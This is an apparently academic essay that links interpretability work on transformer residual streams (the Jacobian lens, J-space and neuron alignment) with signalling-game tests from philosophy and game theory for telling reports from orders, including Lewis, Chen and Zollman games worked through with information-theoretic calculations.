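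*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how many directions at the first layer still have a substantial effect at the last. It used the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian from the first layer to the last had an effective rank of about 7, in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. This bottleneck comes from training. In the open model OLMo, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 after 1.4 million steps.

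Neither measure counts readers, and both give little weight to directions that vary only slightly or transmit weakly. Some of the dimensions that Oskin describes as free may therefore matter.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) selected a set of directions in Anthropic's Claude models by their effect on what the model might say, then measured how the weights align with them. Most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

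Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the Jacobian of the final stream with respect to the stream at layer $\ell$. They averaged it over a thousand texts, over starting positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives $W_U J_\ell$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in the stream. The further the stream extends along the vector for "spider", the more disposed the model is, averaged over many contexts, to produce "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model could mention, whether or not it is about to. For example, "spider" shows up in the middle layers when the model works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has,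 although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can reach almost any point. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as only the points you can reach by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. In the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, around 25 of these vectors are typically active at once. They account for at most a tenth of the stream's variance, so a measure like the participation ratio would barely reflect them. Yet in experiments that swapped one concept for another, this part of the stream had most of the effect on the model's answers.

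Gurnee and colleagues tested how the weights treat J-lens vectors by feeding 2,000 of them, one at a time, into the next layer's MLP and measuring the size of its output. In the middle layers, the output was up to about ten times as large as for random directions. At every layer, directions written by single neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs close in size to those for random directions. The researchers caution that this test is an approximation, since an MLP's response also depends on what else is in the stream. The test also measures the MLP's total response, which a few strongly tuned neurons could produce.

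To measure breadth, they examined each neuron separately. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite stream vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They sorted these directions by how closely each belonged to the J-space, drew 2,000 from each of six bands, and found which one best matched each neuron's reading weights. If the matches were spread evenly, each band would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. The band closest to the J-space had up to 42%, and the furthest had 6%. The neurons' writing weights showed the same order, but the effect peaked in later layers.

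They repeated the test without the autoencoder, using equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in adjacent layers. In the middle layers, 60% to 65% of neurons best matched a J-lens vector, against 50% by chance. In earlier layers, the figure was about 15%. The middle-layer preference is real but much weaker than the ten-fold output suggests. The test also counts matches for a whole group of directions, so it could give the same result if each J-lens vector had a few readers of its own.

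Gurnee and colleagues also tested directions one at a time. For each direction, they found the neurons whose alignment with it exceeded 99.9% of random alignments, and summed the squares of those alignments. J-lens vectors scored well above random directions for both the neurons that read them and the neurons that write them, while single neurons' directions scored no higher than random ones. This sum comes closer to measuring how widely a single vector is read, although it still mixes the number of connections with their strength.

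Part of the result for readers follows from how the lens works. A change in the stream can affect a neuron only along the neuron's reading direction, $w_{\text{in}}$, so tracing the model's output back to the stream adds a multiple of each next-layer neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ to the J-lens vectors. Because these vectors are partly made of reading directions, they should align with reading weights better than arbitrary vectors do. The result for writers is more informative because the lens doesn't use the layers before $\ell$.

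For attention heads, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much the response to a direction varied from head to head. J-lens vectors scored far above random directions for the value and output matrices, but only somewhat above them for keys and queries. A high score means some heads carry a direction much more strongly than others, which is evidence of specialised readers more than of many readers. This can be consistent with Wang's finding that heads mostly score below chance with each other through values, because Wang compared whole heads in other models, and two heads can share a few directions while otherwise reading and writing different ones.

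Some heads appear to specialise in passing the contents of the J-space to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of middle-layer heads that were strongest at carrying J-lens vectors and writing them back in the same direction. Readers at a later position can therefore get the vector in much the same form as readers at the original one, whereas the relaying head described earlier changed the form of what it passed on. When they switched these heads off, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked words in the lens remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's top choice for the next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

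### From aligned weights to signals

That experiment ran the model on text, whereas the coupling coefficient and the tests on neurons describe only its weights. Wang calls his map one of potential connectivity because two neurons can be perfectly aligned even if the first is never active on the texts people give the model. His check suggests that the most closely aligned pairs do pass signals. On ordinary text, their activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But neurons can also be active together because both respond to the same earlier component.

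A signal also has no particular effect until a component responds to it. Oskin wrote directions into layer 8 of his model and measured how much they promoted an unrelated word, with and without an added neuron that read them. The direction alone promoted the word by a factor of 1.1, the neuron alone had no effect, and the two together promoted it by a factor of 3.5.

Even a confirmed response does not establish what the signal means, because the coupling coefficient ignores both the sign of what a reader picks up and what the reader does afterwards. Suppose a head writes a vector along the direction that marks a passage as French. One neuron may read along that direction and raise the scores of French words. Another may read along the opposite direction, so that it activates when the passage is not in French, and raise the scores of English words. Both neurons have the same coupling coefficient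 with the head.

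## Tests for telling indicative from imperative signals

Philosophers and game theorists have proposed several tests for whether a signal from one sender to one receiver reports something or directs the receiver. They depend on which player works out what to do, how much information the signal carries about states and acts, or whether the signal alone determines the act. Millikan's view challenges all of them, since she holds that the simplest signals do both at once.

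### Who works out what to do

Lewis classifies a signal by who has to deliberate for the pair to do well. It is indicative if the receiver has to deliberate and the sender does not, and imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver must not. If the players' behavior fits both descriptions, the signal is neutral. Huttegger's example of an imperative is a doctor, who usually tells patients what to do rather than what is wrong with them, because they couldn't work out the treatment themselves.

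Huttegger also applies the test to California ground squirrels, which seem to have one alarm call for aerial predators and another for ground predators. But they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is close, or the "ground" call for a bird that is far away. He suggests that the calls differ in urgency. When a predator is close, the other squirrels should run for their holes without stopping to think, so the call is imperative. When it is distant, they have time to look around and choose what to do, so the call is indicative.

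In the basic Lewis game, neither player can choose whether to deliberate, so Huttegger gave both players this choice. Each player's payoff is either 1 or 0. In state 1, both get 1 only if the sender deliberates, the receiver doesn't, and the receiver performs act 1. In state 2, both get 1 only if the receiver deliberates, the sender doesn't, and the receiver performs act 2. Only two of the game's 54 pure-strategy equilibria are strict. In both, the signal for state 1 is imperative and the signal for state 2 is indicative. Every simulated population evolved to one of these two equilibria, and each came up about half the time.

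A second version of the model gives a payoff of ½ when the right act follows but the wrong player deliberated. This adds four strict equilibria in which one player deliberates in both states and the other never does, so all the signals are of one kind. Populations reached each of these about 5% of the time, and each of the original two about 40% of the time. As the ½ rises towards 1, it matters less who deliberates, so the distinction between the two kinds of signal matters less too. The test therefore needs situations in which the payoff is lower when the wrong player deliberates.

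According to Chen, Franke finds it strange, at least for a linguist, to define the distinction by whether a speaker or listener deliberated. Field linguists do not identify imperatives that way, and Franke would rather use the criteria linguists use to tell clause types apart across languages. Chen notes that this objection does not straightforwardly apply to animal signals, which Huttegger also had in mind. It applies no better to a test for the residual stream, which has no clauses to classify.

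Another objection, which Chen credits to Kevin Zollman, is harder to avoid. In Huttegger's two best equilibria, every signal reveals both the state and the act perfectly, but we would expect a report to reveal only the state and an order to reveal only the act.

### Bits about states and bits about acts

Mutual information makes this expectation measurable. For a state $S$ and a signal $M$ it is

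$$I(S;M) = H(S) - H(S \mid M)$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the state in bits, and $H(S \mid M)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. The same formula with the act $A$ in place of $S$ gives $I(A;M)$. A signal is predominantly imperative if $I(A;M)$ is the larger of the two, and predominantly indicative if $I(S;M)$ is.

In the basic Lewis game, the two states are equally likely, and so are the two acts. The signal removes all the uncertainty about both, which is one bit for the state and one bit for the act. This tie agrees with Lewis's verdict that such signals are neutral between indicative and imperative.

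Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain Signals Are Predominantly Imperative*, applied the signalling model to pain, with the sender and the receiver inside one body. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) describes their game. Without inflammation, the best response is to protect the body part with low priority under mild pressure and with high priority under severe pressure. The game also has states with inflammation. If all the states are equally likely, the signals carry more information about acts than about states, so pain is predominantly imperative in this game.

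A simplified version with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose that the four combinations of mild or severe pressure, with or without inflammation, are equally likely, and that inflammation makes high-priority protection the best response even to mild pressure. Low priority is then best in one combination and high priority in the other three. If the body has one signal for each response, the signal determines the response and so carries all 0.81 bits of information about it. But it carries only 0.31 bits about whether the pressure was mild or severe, because the high-priority signal can occur with either.

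This verdict depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the combination of pressure and inflammation, then the signal carries 0.81 bits about it, and we are back to a tie. The same holds in general. Once the state includes everything that determines the signal, $I(S;M)$ equals the signal's whole uncertainty, $H(M)$, and no act can share more information with the signal than that. To get an imperative verdict, we have to leave something that influences the signal out of the state, or else compare proportions instead of bits. (In the example, the signal removes all the uncertainty about the act, but only 0.81 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the combined state.)

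Acts are no easier to specify. *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) examines the types of action an imperative theory of pain could refer to, and argues that none meets the theory's own standards of necessity and sufficiency.

*A model of interaction semantics* (2020) objects to measuring meaning in bits at all. Two different characters might each carry one bit about the same person's actions, so an order to stop and an order to go could have the same measurement. This is a good objection to treating the number of bits as the signal's content, but it is less of a problem for the test, which is only meant to identify what kind of content a signal has.

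### Whether the signal settles the act

Many languages mark the difference between reports and orders with a separate part of the sentence, and Chen models this with signals that have parts. In his Marked Signaling Game, the state has three components, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each with two possible values, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The sender observes $A$ and $B$ and sends a message made of two parts, $N$ and $M$. The receiver observes the message and $C$, then chooses between two acts. Both players get 1 for the right act and 0 for the wrong one. The right acts are as follows.

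| What the sender observes | Right act if $C$ is $c_1$ | Right act if $C$ is $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, $b_1$ | act 1 | act 1 |
| $a_1$, $b_2$ | act 2 | act 2 |
| $a_2$, $b_1$ | act 1 | act 2 |
| $a_2$, $b_2$ | act 2 | act 1 |

When $A$ is $a_1$, knowing $B$ is enough to choose the right act. When it is $a_2$, the receiver also has to know $C$.

No two rows of the table are alike, so the receiver can always choose correctly only if the sender uses a different message for each row. There are 24 ways to assign four messages to four rows, and each gives a strict equilibrium with the full payoff. In eight of them, which Chen calls non-cross-cutting, one part of the message tracks $A$ and the other tracks $B$. In the other 16, the cross-cutting equilibria, one part of the message tracks only whether $A$ and $B$ have matching values. For instance, it might be $m_1$ for both $a_1 b_1$ and $a_2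 b_2$. When simulated players who learned by reinforcement reached one of the 24 equilibria, it was non-cross-cutting about a third of the time, as expected from the share of such equilibria in the total.

In one non-cross-cutting equilibrium, $n_1$ goes with $a_1$, $n_2$ with $a_2$, $m_1$ with $b_1$ and $m_2$ with $b_2$. A receiver who gets $n_1 m_1$ can act at once, while one who gets $n_2 m_1$ learns that $B$ is $b_1$ but still has to look at $C$. Chen therefore reads $n_1$ as an imperative marker and $n_2$ as an indicative one. The two messages share the content $b_1$, much as "Close the door" and "The door is closed" share content about the door.

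Tests based on sufficiency and on information can classify the same message differently. Before the message $n_1 m_1$ arrives, there are eight possible states and two possible acts. The message leaves two states and one act, so it gives 2 bits about the state and 1 bit about the act. It is mainly indicative if we count bits, but imperative by Chen's test, because the receiver needs nothing else to choose the act.

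Chen concedes that his game can be read another way. Since $n_1$ and $n_2$ track $a_1$ and $a_2$, one could say that they simply mean $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that every message in the game is a report. He does not claim to rule this out and argues only that his own reading is plausible. He suggests that the objection would be less attractive if the receiver first had to decide whether to consult $C$, because $N$ would then guide a separate choice.

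Chen's definition is for messages with a marker. If we apply the sufficiency condition without the marker to the basic Lewis game, both signals become imperative, since the receiver has nothing else to consult. Sufficiency classifies signals that the other tests leave tied, but it considers only the receiver, so a signal that the receiver relies on exclusively counts as imperative however closely it tracks the world.

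### Signals that describe and direct at once

Millikan would accept that such a signal directs, but would say that it can also describe. Her definitions rest on function, roughly the effect that explains why something keeps being reproduced. A representation is directive if one of its functions is to guide its users to bring about some outcome. It is descriptive if some condition must hold for its users to succeed in the way they were designed to. The hen's food call meets both definitions.

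Millikan argues that an animal can separate indicative from imperative content only if it can combine facts with goals and also store facts that have no immediate use, or goals that it can't yet act on. Her example of a pure description is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. How they use it depends on what else they believe and want.

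A signal can both describe and direct even if its receiver stores the information before acting on it. Some evidence suggests that a honeybee that follows another bee's dance first marks the location of the nectar on an inner map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, then in Millikan's view both the mark and the dance still describe where the nectar is and direct the bee to it.

The main objection is that this makes pushmi-pullyu signals far too common. Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that theories like Millikan's make every representation a pushmi-pullyu. Such theories define a representation by its place between a producer and a consumer. The consumer's function is to produce certain effects, so the representation directs it to produce them. Some condition in the world helps explain the consumer's past successes, so the representation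 also describes that condition. Pure reports and pure orders would then be impossible, although Millikan's theory was supposed to help explain where they come from.

Artiga uses an imaginary case about beavers to argue that a signal can be directive without having a fixed response. Beavers slap the water with their tails when danger is near. Suppose that some respond by hiding, some by running away, some by guarding the burrow and some by stopping to think. On the theory, the splash can still describe a predator, because a predator's presence is the condition under which all these responses have been useful. But identifying that condition requires first picking out the set of responses, so, Artiga argues, the splash directs that set. Millikan rejects this account of her position. Artiga allows that a signal with one fixed response may have a much more definite directive content than a signal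 with many responses. So even if every signal both describes and directs, signals can still differ in how closely they fix the response, with Chen's condition as the extreme case.

### What counts as an act inside a transformer

To apply these tests to one writer and one reader in a transformer, we need a signal, a state and an act. The state can be the language of a passage, and the signal can be a direction that tracks that language. The act is a problem because nearly all readers do the same kind of thing: they add another vector to the stream.

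We could count the added vector as the act. That keeps the test to a single reader, but it makes an act look much like another signal. We could instead count the resulting change in the next-token scores, which is closer to behavior, but that change usually passes through many later components, so it isn't the response of one reader.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes three effects that a direction can have once a component writes it. The direction can raise the scores of certain output tokens through the unembedding, change what its position attends to, or change how strongly its position attracts attention from later ones. Raising token scores is the most like an act in a signalling game, because the effect leaves the network. The other two are more like deciding where to look. A direction can have a precise effect on attention without any link to a recognisable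 token, so a researcher who counts only token scores as acts will miss it.

The term "deliberation" applies loosely to transformers. Huttegger uses it for any mechanism that processes inputs and produces an output, such as a cell that reacts to several signals together, so a neuron qualifies. Suppose the text includes an instruction to answer in another language. If the sender combines that instruction with the language of the passage and writes a vector that simply promotes French words, the sender has deliberated. The receiver deliberates instead if the sender writes only the language of the passage and leaves the receiver to combine it with the instruction.

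But the model behind the test requires a choice, and a neuron can't choose, because it computes the same formula at every token, whether or not the result is useful. The closest thing to a penalty is depth, since any work left to a later layer must be finished before the unembedding. The writer also reads from earlier components, so where the sender's deliberation begins depends on where we decide the signal begins.

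The information test is easy to compute once the signal's values are divided into ranges, but the choice of state matters even more here than it did for pain. A transformer computes the stream deterministically from the text. If the state is the whole text so far, it determines the signal, so the signal can never carry more information about an act than about the state. If the state is a label such as "French", the test's result may change with the label.

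A further limit, which *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, is that a system can share a lot of information with a variable without having any state that represents it, in the sense of a state whose content affects later processing. For example, a direction might track the language of a passage perfectly even if no reader in the network uses that direction.

### Measuring sufficiency at a reader

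Chen's condition translates best to transformers because it concerns the receiver's rule, which we can inspect directly in a transformer. For example, an instruction early in a text could be either to keep to the language of each passage or to switch between French and English. It applies only to some passages, and the model should respond to the rest in the language they are written in. This has the structure of Chen's game, where $A$ is whether the instruction applies, $B$ is the language of the passage, $C$ is the instruction itself, and the acts are to promote French words or English words. The language determines the act when the instruction doesn't apply, but when it does, either act can be the right response to the same signal, depending on the instruction.

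A reader in a transformer may respond to anything else in the stream, so the rest of the stream takes the place of $C$. Write the stream as $h = s\phi + r$, where $\phi$ is the signal's direction (with length one), $s$ is its value and $r$ is everything else. If the reader computes $f(h)$, an experimenter can raise $s$ by a fixed amount $\delta$, leave $r$ alone, and record how the response changes:

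$$\Delta(r) = f\big((s+\delta)\phi + r\big) - f(s\phi + r)$$

Repeating this over many texts gives a collection of changes. One simple way to score how consistent they are is

$$\kappa = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\Delta\|^2\big]}$$

which is 1 if the change is the same every time and 0 if the changes cancel out on average. The table gives the score for three simple readers when $s$ rises from 0 to 1. Besides $s$, the second and third readers respond to another clue in the stream, which is present in half of the texts.

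| Reader | Change without the clue | Change with the clue | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unembedding, which adds $s$ to a token's score | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| A neuron that is active only if the signal and the clue are both present | 0 | +1 | ½ |
| A reader that multiplies $s$ by +1 if the clue is present and by −1 if it is not | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The third reader behaves like Chen's receiver when $C$ matters. An ordinary ReLU neuron can't behave this way, because raising $s$ either never lowers its output or never raises it. A gated neuron can, because it multiplies the values it reads along two directions.

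A score of 1 does not fully meet Chen's condition. The unembedding always adds the same amount to a French word's logit (if we hold the normalisation scale fixed), but whether that word has the highest logit depends on every other contribution. The signal is therefore sufficient for raising the logit but not for producing the word. To apply Chen's condition in full, we also have to check how much the reader's whole response varies between texts in which $s$ is the same.

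Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran a similar experiment on directions found by sparse autoencoders. They removed each direction in many contexts where it was active and compared the resulting changes in the next-token scores. Few directions changed the scores along one consistent line. Directions that carried static information, such as facts, more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, though usually more than one. Directions involved in context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects.

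If the act is the model's output, few of these directions come close to determining it alone. The result doesn't show how individual readers respond, because removing a direction from the stream removes it for all of them, and later layers process whatever those readers write. A direction might have the same effect on each of its immediate readers and still have very different effects on the output.

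Normalisation also prevents almost any reader from getting a perfect score, because it makes the size of every response depend on the length of the whole vector. Sufficiency in a transformer is therefore a matter of degree. A neuron's score can also change with the choice of texts, since a neuron that needs a clue looks fully consistent when every text contains it.

A more serious difficulty is that a component can respond consistently to a signal without carrying out an instruction. A head might copy the French signal to a later position in the same form, whatever else the stream contains. Its response is fully consistent, but it has only passed the signal on. The mark on the honeybee's map raises the same problem, and Millikan's answer was to ask what the bee then does with the mark. Here, that means following the copy to the components that read it, of which there may be many.

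## Signalling games with one sender and several receivers

When a head copies a signal to a later position, the signal may gain several new readers, which may use it in quite different ways. The tests so far assume a single receiver. With several, we also have to decide which receiver's act counts when we ask what a signal directs.

### One sender and a team

Skyrms describes a teamwork game in which the sender, like a foreman or a commander, knows what has to happen but needs other people to do it. The sender observes one of four equally likely states and sends each of two receivers one of two signals. Each receiver sees only its own signal and chooses between two acts, A1 and A2. All three players get a payoff of 1 if the pair of acts suits the state, and 0 if it doesn't.

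| State | Right act for receiver 1 | Right act for receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A1 |
| 2 | A1 | A2 |
| 3 | A2 | A1 |
| 4 | A2 | A2 |

The team can succeed in every state only if each receiver responds to its two signals with different acts. Each receiver has two rules that do this, which makes four combinations, and exactly one sender rule works with each combination. These four signalling systems are the game's only strict equilibria. In the standard model of evolution, a population that starts close enough to one of them moves to it.

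Skyrms remarks that the receivers are in effect playing a small game with each other, and that the state determines which game it is. We can think of the sender as telling them which game they are in or which acts are best, and he regards these two descriptions as equivalent in games this simple.

Together, the two signals carry 2 bits about the state and 2 bits about the pair of acts. The signal to receiver 1 carries only 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the state, so it narrows the four states down to two. It also carries 1 bit about receiver 1's act, which is enough to determine that act, but no information about what receiver 2 will do.

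Suppose the sender has to broadcast. If it has only two signals, the receivers can produce only two pairs of acts, so the team succeeds in at most half the states. With four signals, one for each state, the team can succeed every time if receiver 1 performs A1 on signals 1 and 2, and receiver 2 performs A1 on signals 1 and 3. The acts and payoffs are the same as before. But each receiver now gets 2 bits about the state and uses only one of them so, if we compare bits, the signal has become mainly a report.

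A residual stream can fit both descriptions at once. In the earlier example, a head writes $(u, 0, v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are each 0 or 1. If the four combinations stand for the four states, the whole vector is a broadcast that identifies the state. But reader A picks up only $u$ and reader B only $v$, so each gets what a receiver in Skyrms's original game gets. The head has sent one report if we take the signal to be the vector it writes, and two signals closer to orders if we take the signal to be the projection that a reader picks up.

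### The same signal or the same response

Kevin Zollman's *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011) uses two receivers to separate reports from orders. As Chen describes the game, it has two states, two signals and two acts, and the receivers have to coordinate by acting differently. The sender can send both receivers the same signal or different ones.

Suppose a rowing boat has two rowers, with one oar each, and a cox who can see ahead and steers by calling to them. If there is a rock on the right, the boat has to turn left, so the rower on the right should pull while the rower on the left backs water, which means pushing the oar the other way. If the rock is on the left, they should do the reverse. The two cases are equally likely, and all three get 1 if they miss the rock and 0 if they hit it.

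Chen's summary prints the same rewarded pair of acts for both states, which appears to be a slip. In both equilibria Chen describes, the receivers reverse their acts in the second state, which would earn them nothing under the printed payoffs. The receivers would also not need a signal if the same pair of acts were always right. The calculations below therefore assume that the second state rewards the reversed pair, as in the boat example.

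Four arrangements then give the full payoff in both states. In two, which Zollman calls assertive equilibria, both receivers get the same signal but respond differently, as when the cox shouts "Rock on the right!" and one rower pulls while the other backs water. In the other two, the directive equilibria, the receivers get different signals but follow the same rule. For example, the cox says "Pull!" to one rower and "Back!" to the other, and both rowers would respond to either word in the same way.

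A little notation shows what separates the two. Write the state as $s$, the receiver as $r$ and the right act as $a$, each 0 or 1, and let $\oplus$ give 0 when two numbers are equal and 1 when they differ. In this game

$$a = s \oplus r$$

so the right act depends on the state and the receiver together. In an assertive equilibrium the signal is $m = s$, and the receivers' rules do the combining, since each receiver performs $m \oplus r$. In a directive equilibrium the sender does the combining and sends $m = s \oplus r$, which the receiver simply carries out. This is close to Lewis's idea that an order is a signal whose sender has done the deliberating, although nobody in Zollman's game chooses whether to deliberate.

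### Three ways of counting the bits

Zollman defines a signal as indicative if it carries perfect information about the state but not the act, and imperative if it carries perfect information about the act but not the state. Whether a signal in this game meets either condition depends on how we treat the two receivers.

We can measure the information for one receiver at a time. For the rower on the right, "Rock on the right!" always occurs with one state and one act, so it carries 1 bit about each. "Pull!" also occurs with one state and one act when it is addressed to this rower. In both equilibria, the signal therefore carries as much information about the state as about the act, as in Lewis's game with a single receiver.

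Chen reports that Zollman's result for the assertive equilibria comes from averaging across receivers. This amounts to picking a receiver at random on each occasion and recording its signal and its act, but not which receiver it is. In the assertive equilibrium, "Rock on the right!" identifies the state, but the rower we picked is equally likely to pull or back water, so the signal carries 1 bit about the state and none about the act. In the directive equilibrium, a rower who hears "Pull!" always pulls, but this is the rower on the right in one state and the rower on the left in the other, so the signal carries 1 bit about the act and none about the state.

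We have to average before we calculate the bits. If we calculate the bits for each rower first and then average, the mean of 1 and 1 is still 1. Below, I(A;M) refers to the value we calculate after pooling the receivers in this way.

The last option is to treat the two receivers' acts as a single combined act, which has two possible values in this game. The shared signal determines both the state and the combined act in the assertive equilibrium, as does the pair of signals in the directive equilibrium.

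| How we count | Same signal to both: bits about state, act | Different signals: bits about state, act |
|---|---|---|
| Each receiver alone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Receivers pooled | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Receivers together | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

So Zollman's distinction appears only when we pool the receivers and leave out the fact that each rower knows which side of the boat they are on.

### What could justify pooling

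One defence is that a signal in a shared language should mean whatever stays constant from one listener to the next. For "Pull!" this is the act, whereas for "Rock on the right!" it is the state. An outsider who overheard the calls and watched one rower at a time, without noticing which side the rower was on, could learn only this constant part.

Pooling can also be defended when receivers switch roles. Skyrms discusses models with a single population whose members take different roles on different occasions. A rower who may sit on either side needs only one rule for responding to "Pull!", but the right response to "Rock on the right!" depends on the seat. Pooling therefore reflects a real property of a signal, namely whether receivers can use the same response rule in every role.

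This may not be the difference between reports and orders, though. The cox could shout "Turn left!" to both rowers. They would get the same signal and respond differently, as they do to "Rock on the right!", yet "Turn left!" is plainly an order. Or the cox could say "Rock on your side!" to one rower and "Rock on the other side!" to the other. Whoever hears the first should pull, whichever side they are on, so this is a directive equilibrium made up entirely of reports.

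| | Worded as a report | Worded as an order |
|---|---|---|
| Both rowers get the same signal | "Rock on the right!" | "Turn left!" |
| Each rower gets a different signal | "Rock on your side!" | "Pull!" |

The pooled count distinguishes the rows of this table, and the difference between reports and orders distinguishes its columns. The count has these values because Zollman's game describes states without reference to the receiver, but describes acts by each receiver's movement. If we describe the act as "rowing so as to turn the boat left", the shared signal carries 1 bit about it even after pooling. If we describe the state as "the rock is on this rower's side", "Pull!" carries 1 bit about that too. Zollman could answer that the game specifies the states and acts, so we aren't free to redescribe them. That answer is fair for a stipulated game but less helpful for a network, where nobody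 has specified the states and acts in advance.

Pooling also requires a way to tell when two receivers have got the same signal. This is obvious if the cox shouts, but not if the cox has a separate wire to each rower, with two lamps at the end of each wire. Labelling one rower's lamps "1" and "2" doesn't determine which of the other rower's lamps is "1". Swapping the labels on one wire turns an assertive equilibrium into a directive one, even though the lamps light up and the rowers act as before.

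Treating the receivers together avoids these problems, and it suits this game because the payoff depends on the pair of acts. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) similarly treats signals together in a game with two senders and one receiver. Each sender's signal narrows four states to two, and it takes both signals to identify one. But treating the receivers together gives a tie for both of Zollman's equilibria, so it can't distinguish reports from orders in his game.

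### Orders to everyone

In Zollman's game, a broadcast signal has to be a report only because the receivers must act differently from one another. Suppose instead that a building has four equally likely emergencies. Everyone should leave if there is a fire or a gas leak, and everyone should stay inside if there is a storm or an outdoor chemical spill. A bell sounds for the first two and a siren for the others.

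Identifying the emergency takes 2 bits, and identifying the act takes 1. The bell carries 1 bit about each, which is half the information about the emergency and all the information about the act. Pooling the receivers gives the same result, because they all do the same thing. Treating their combined acts as a single act also gives the same result, because the only combinations that occur are everyone leaving and everyone staying. The bell is therefore imperative by Zollman's definition on every way of counting.

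The verdict depends on proportions, since comparing bits alone would give a tie here, and on the building having fewer signals than emergencies. Four different alarms would work equally well and would carry perfect information about both the emergency and the act, so by Zollman's definition they would be neither indicative nor imperative. Someone could also insist that the bell is still a report that there is a fire or a gas leak. This is the familiar objection about what counts as a state, though all the two emergencies have in common in this game is that people should leave.

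The boat example can be changed in the same way. Suppose there are four equally likely hazards, a rock or a sandbank on either the right or the left, and the cox has only two calls, which both rowers hear. For each rower alone, a call carries 1 of the 2 bits about the hazard and determines the act, so it is imperative. It is also imperative for the rowers together, because it determines their pair of acts. After pooling, it still carries 1 bit about the hazard but none about the act, which makes it mainly a report if we compare bits. In Zollman's original game, pooling broke a tie between report and order. Here it conflicts with the other two counts, which seem more accurate because the natural wording for these calls is "Turn left!" and "Turn right!".

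### Audiences with different interests

Economists have studied games with several receivers because a sender may want them to believe different things, as when a company tells both investors and competitors how well its product is selling. It then matters whether the sender speaks to them together or separately. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) compared public and private messages in a model with two states and two acts for each receiver. In this model, a sender who doesn't randomise reveals either everything or nothing.

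Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, allow for partial information. In their main example, the state is a number between 0 and 1. The sender wants both receivers to choose that number, but each receiver wants to choose the number plus a bias. If the biases are ½ and −½, the sender can't credibly tell either receiver anything in private, because it would gain by misreporting the state. In public it can reveal the state exactly, because a lie that corrects for one receiver's bias moves the other's choice further from the state. Goltsman and Pavlov call this effect mutual discipline. If the biases are 0 and ½, private messages are better because the sender can fully inform the unbiased receiver. A public message would inform neither, since the sender has to treat the two as a single receiver with the average bias of ¼, which is just large enough to rule out any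 credible message.

These conflicts of interest do not arise inside a transformer, because all the components share one training loss and so none corresponds to a biased receiver. In the signalling game, a sender whose receivers have zero bias could reveal everything, in public or in private. Whether a component's signal reaches one reader or many therefore depends on factors such as how much room the stream has and how much signals interfere with each other, rather than on conflicting interests.

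The revelation principle, which Goltsman and Pavlov take from Myerson (1982), applies even without a conflict of interest. It says that a neutral mediator could reproduce the outcome of any communication arrangement. The sender would report to the mediator in confidence, and the mediator would then privately recommend an act to each receiver. In the boat, the mediator would hear "Rock on the right" and say "Pull" to one rower and "Back" to the other. Private recommendations can therefore produce the same acts and payoffs as any set of reports. This doesn't make the reports orders, but we can't tell from a record of states, acts and payoffs alone whether the players were using reports or recommendations.

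### Readers of the residual stream

At a single token position, every component that reads a direction before a later write changes it gets the same value, up to normalisation, so a writer can't send 1 to one reader and −1 to another. This resembles Zollman's assertive equilibrium if the readers respond differently, and the bell if they respond alike. A writer can reach two readers separately through different subspaces, but then the readers are like the rowers with separate wires, and a value in one subspace need not be the same signal as a value in the other.

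Zollman's directive equilibrium has a closer counterpart across positions, because a neuron has the same weights at every token. Suppose a text names either Ann or Bob as the winner of a race and later mentions Ann and then Bob. A head might write a vector at the winner's name and the opposite vector at the loser's, and one neuron might read that direction at both names. If we ignore which position the signal came from, it carries no information about whether Ann or Bob won, but it determines how the neuron responds, so it is imperative by Zollman's definition. Most researchers who found this direction would nevertheless label it "this person won", which is a report of the same kind as "Rock on your side!".

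Pooling different components is harder because two neurons with different output directions never literally perform the same act. Suppose each of two neurons has two possible outputs and all four outputs are distinct. The pooled act then has 2 bits of entropy, and the signal carries 1 bit of information about it. This holds whether the neurons get the same signal or opposite ones, so the contrast Zollman found in the information about acts disappears.

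To compare the two neurons, we need a description of acts that fits both, and the obvious one is an act's effect on the model's output. Skyrms's model of a signalling chain gives some support for this. A sender signals to an intermediary, which then signals to a receiver, and all three get a payoff of 1 if the receiver's act matches the state. The intermediary may have to translate between two sets of signals. Its signal has value only through the receiver's act, much as a neuron's output affects the training loss only through the next-token scores.

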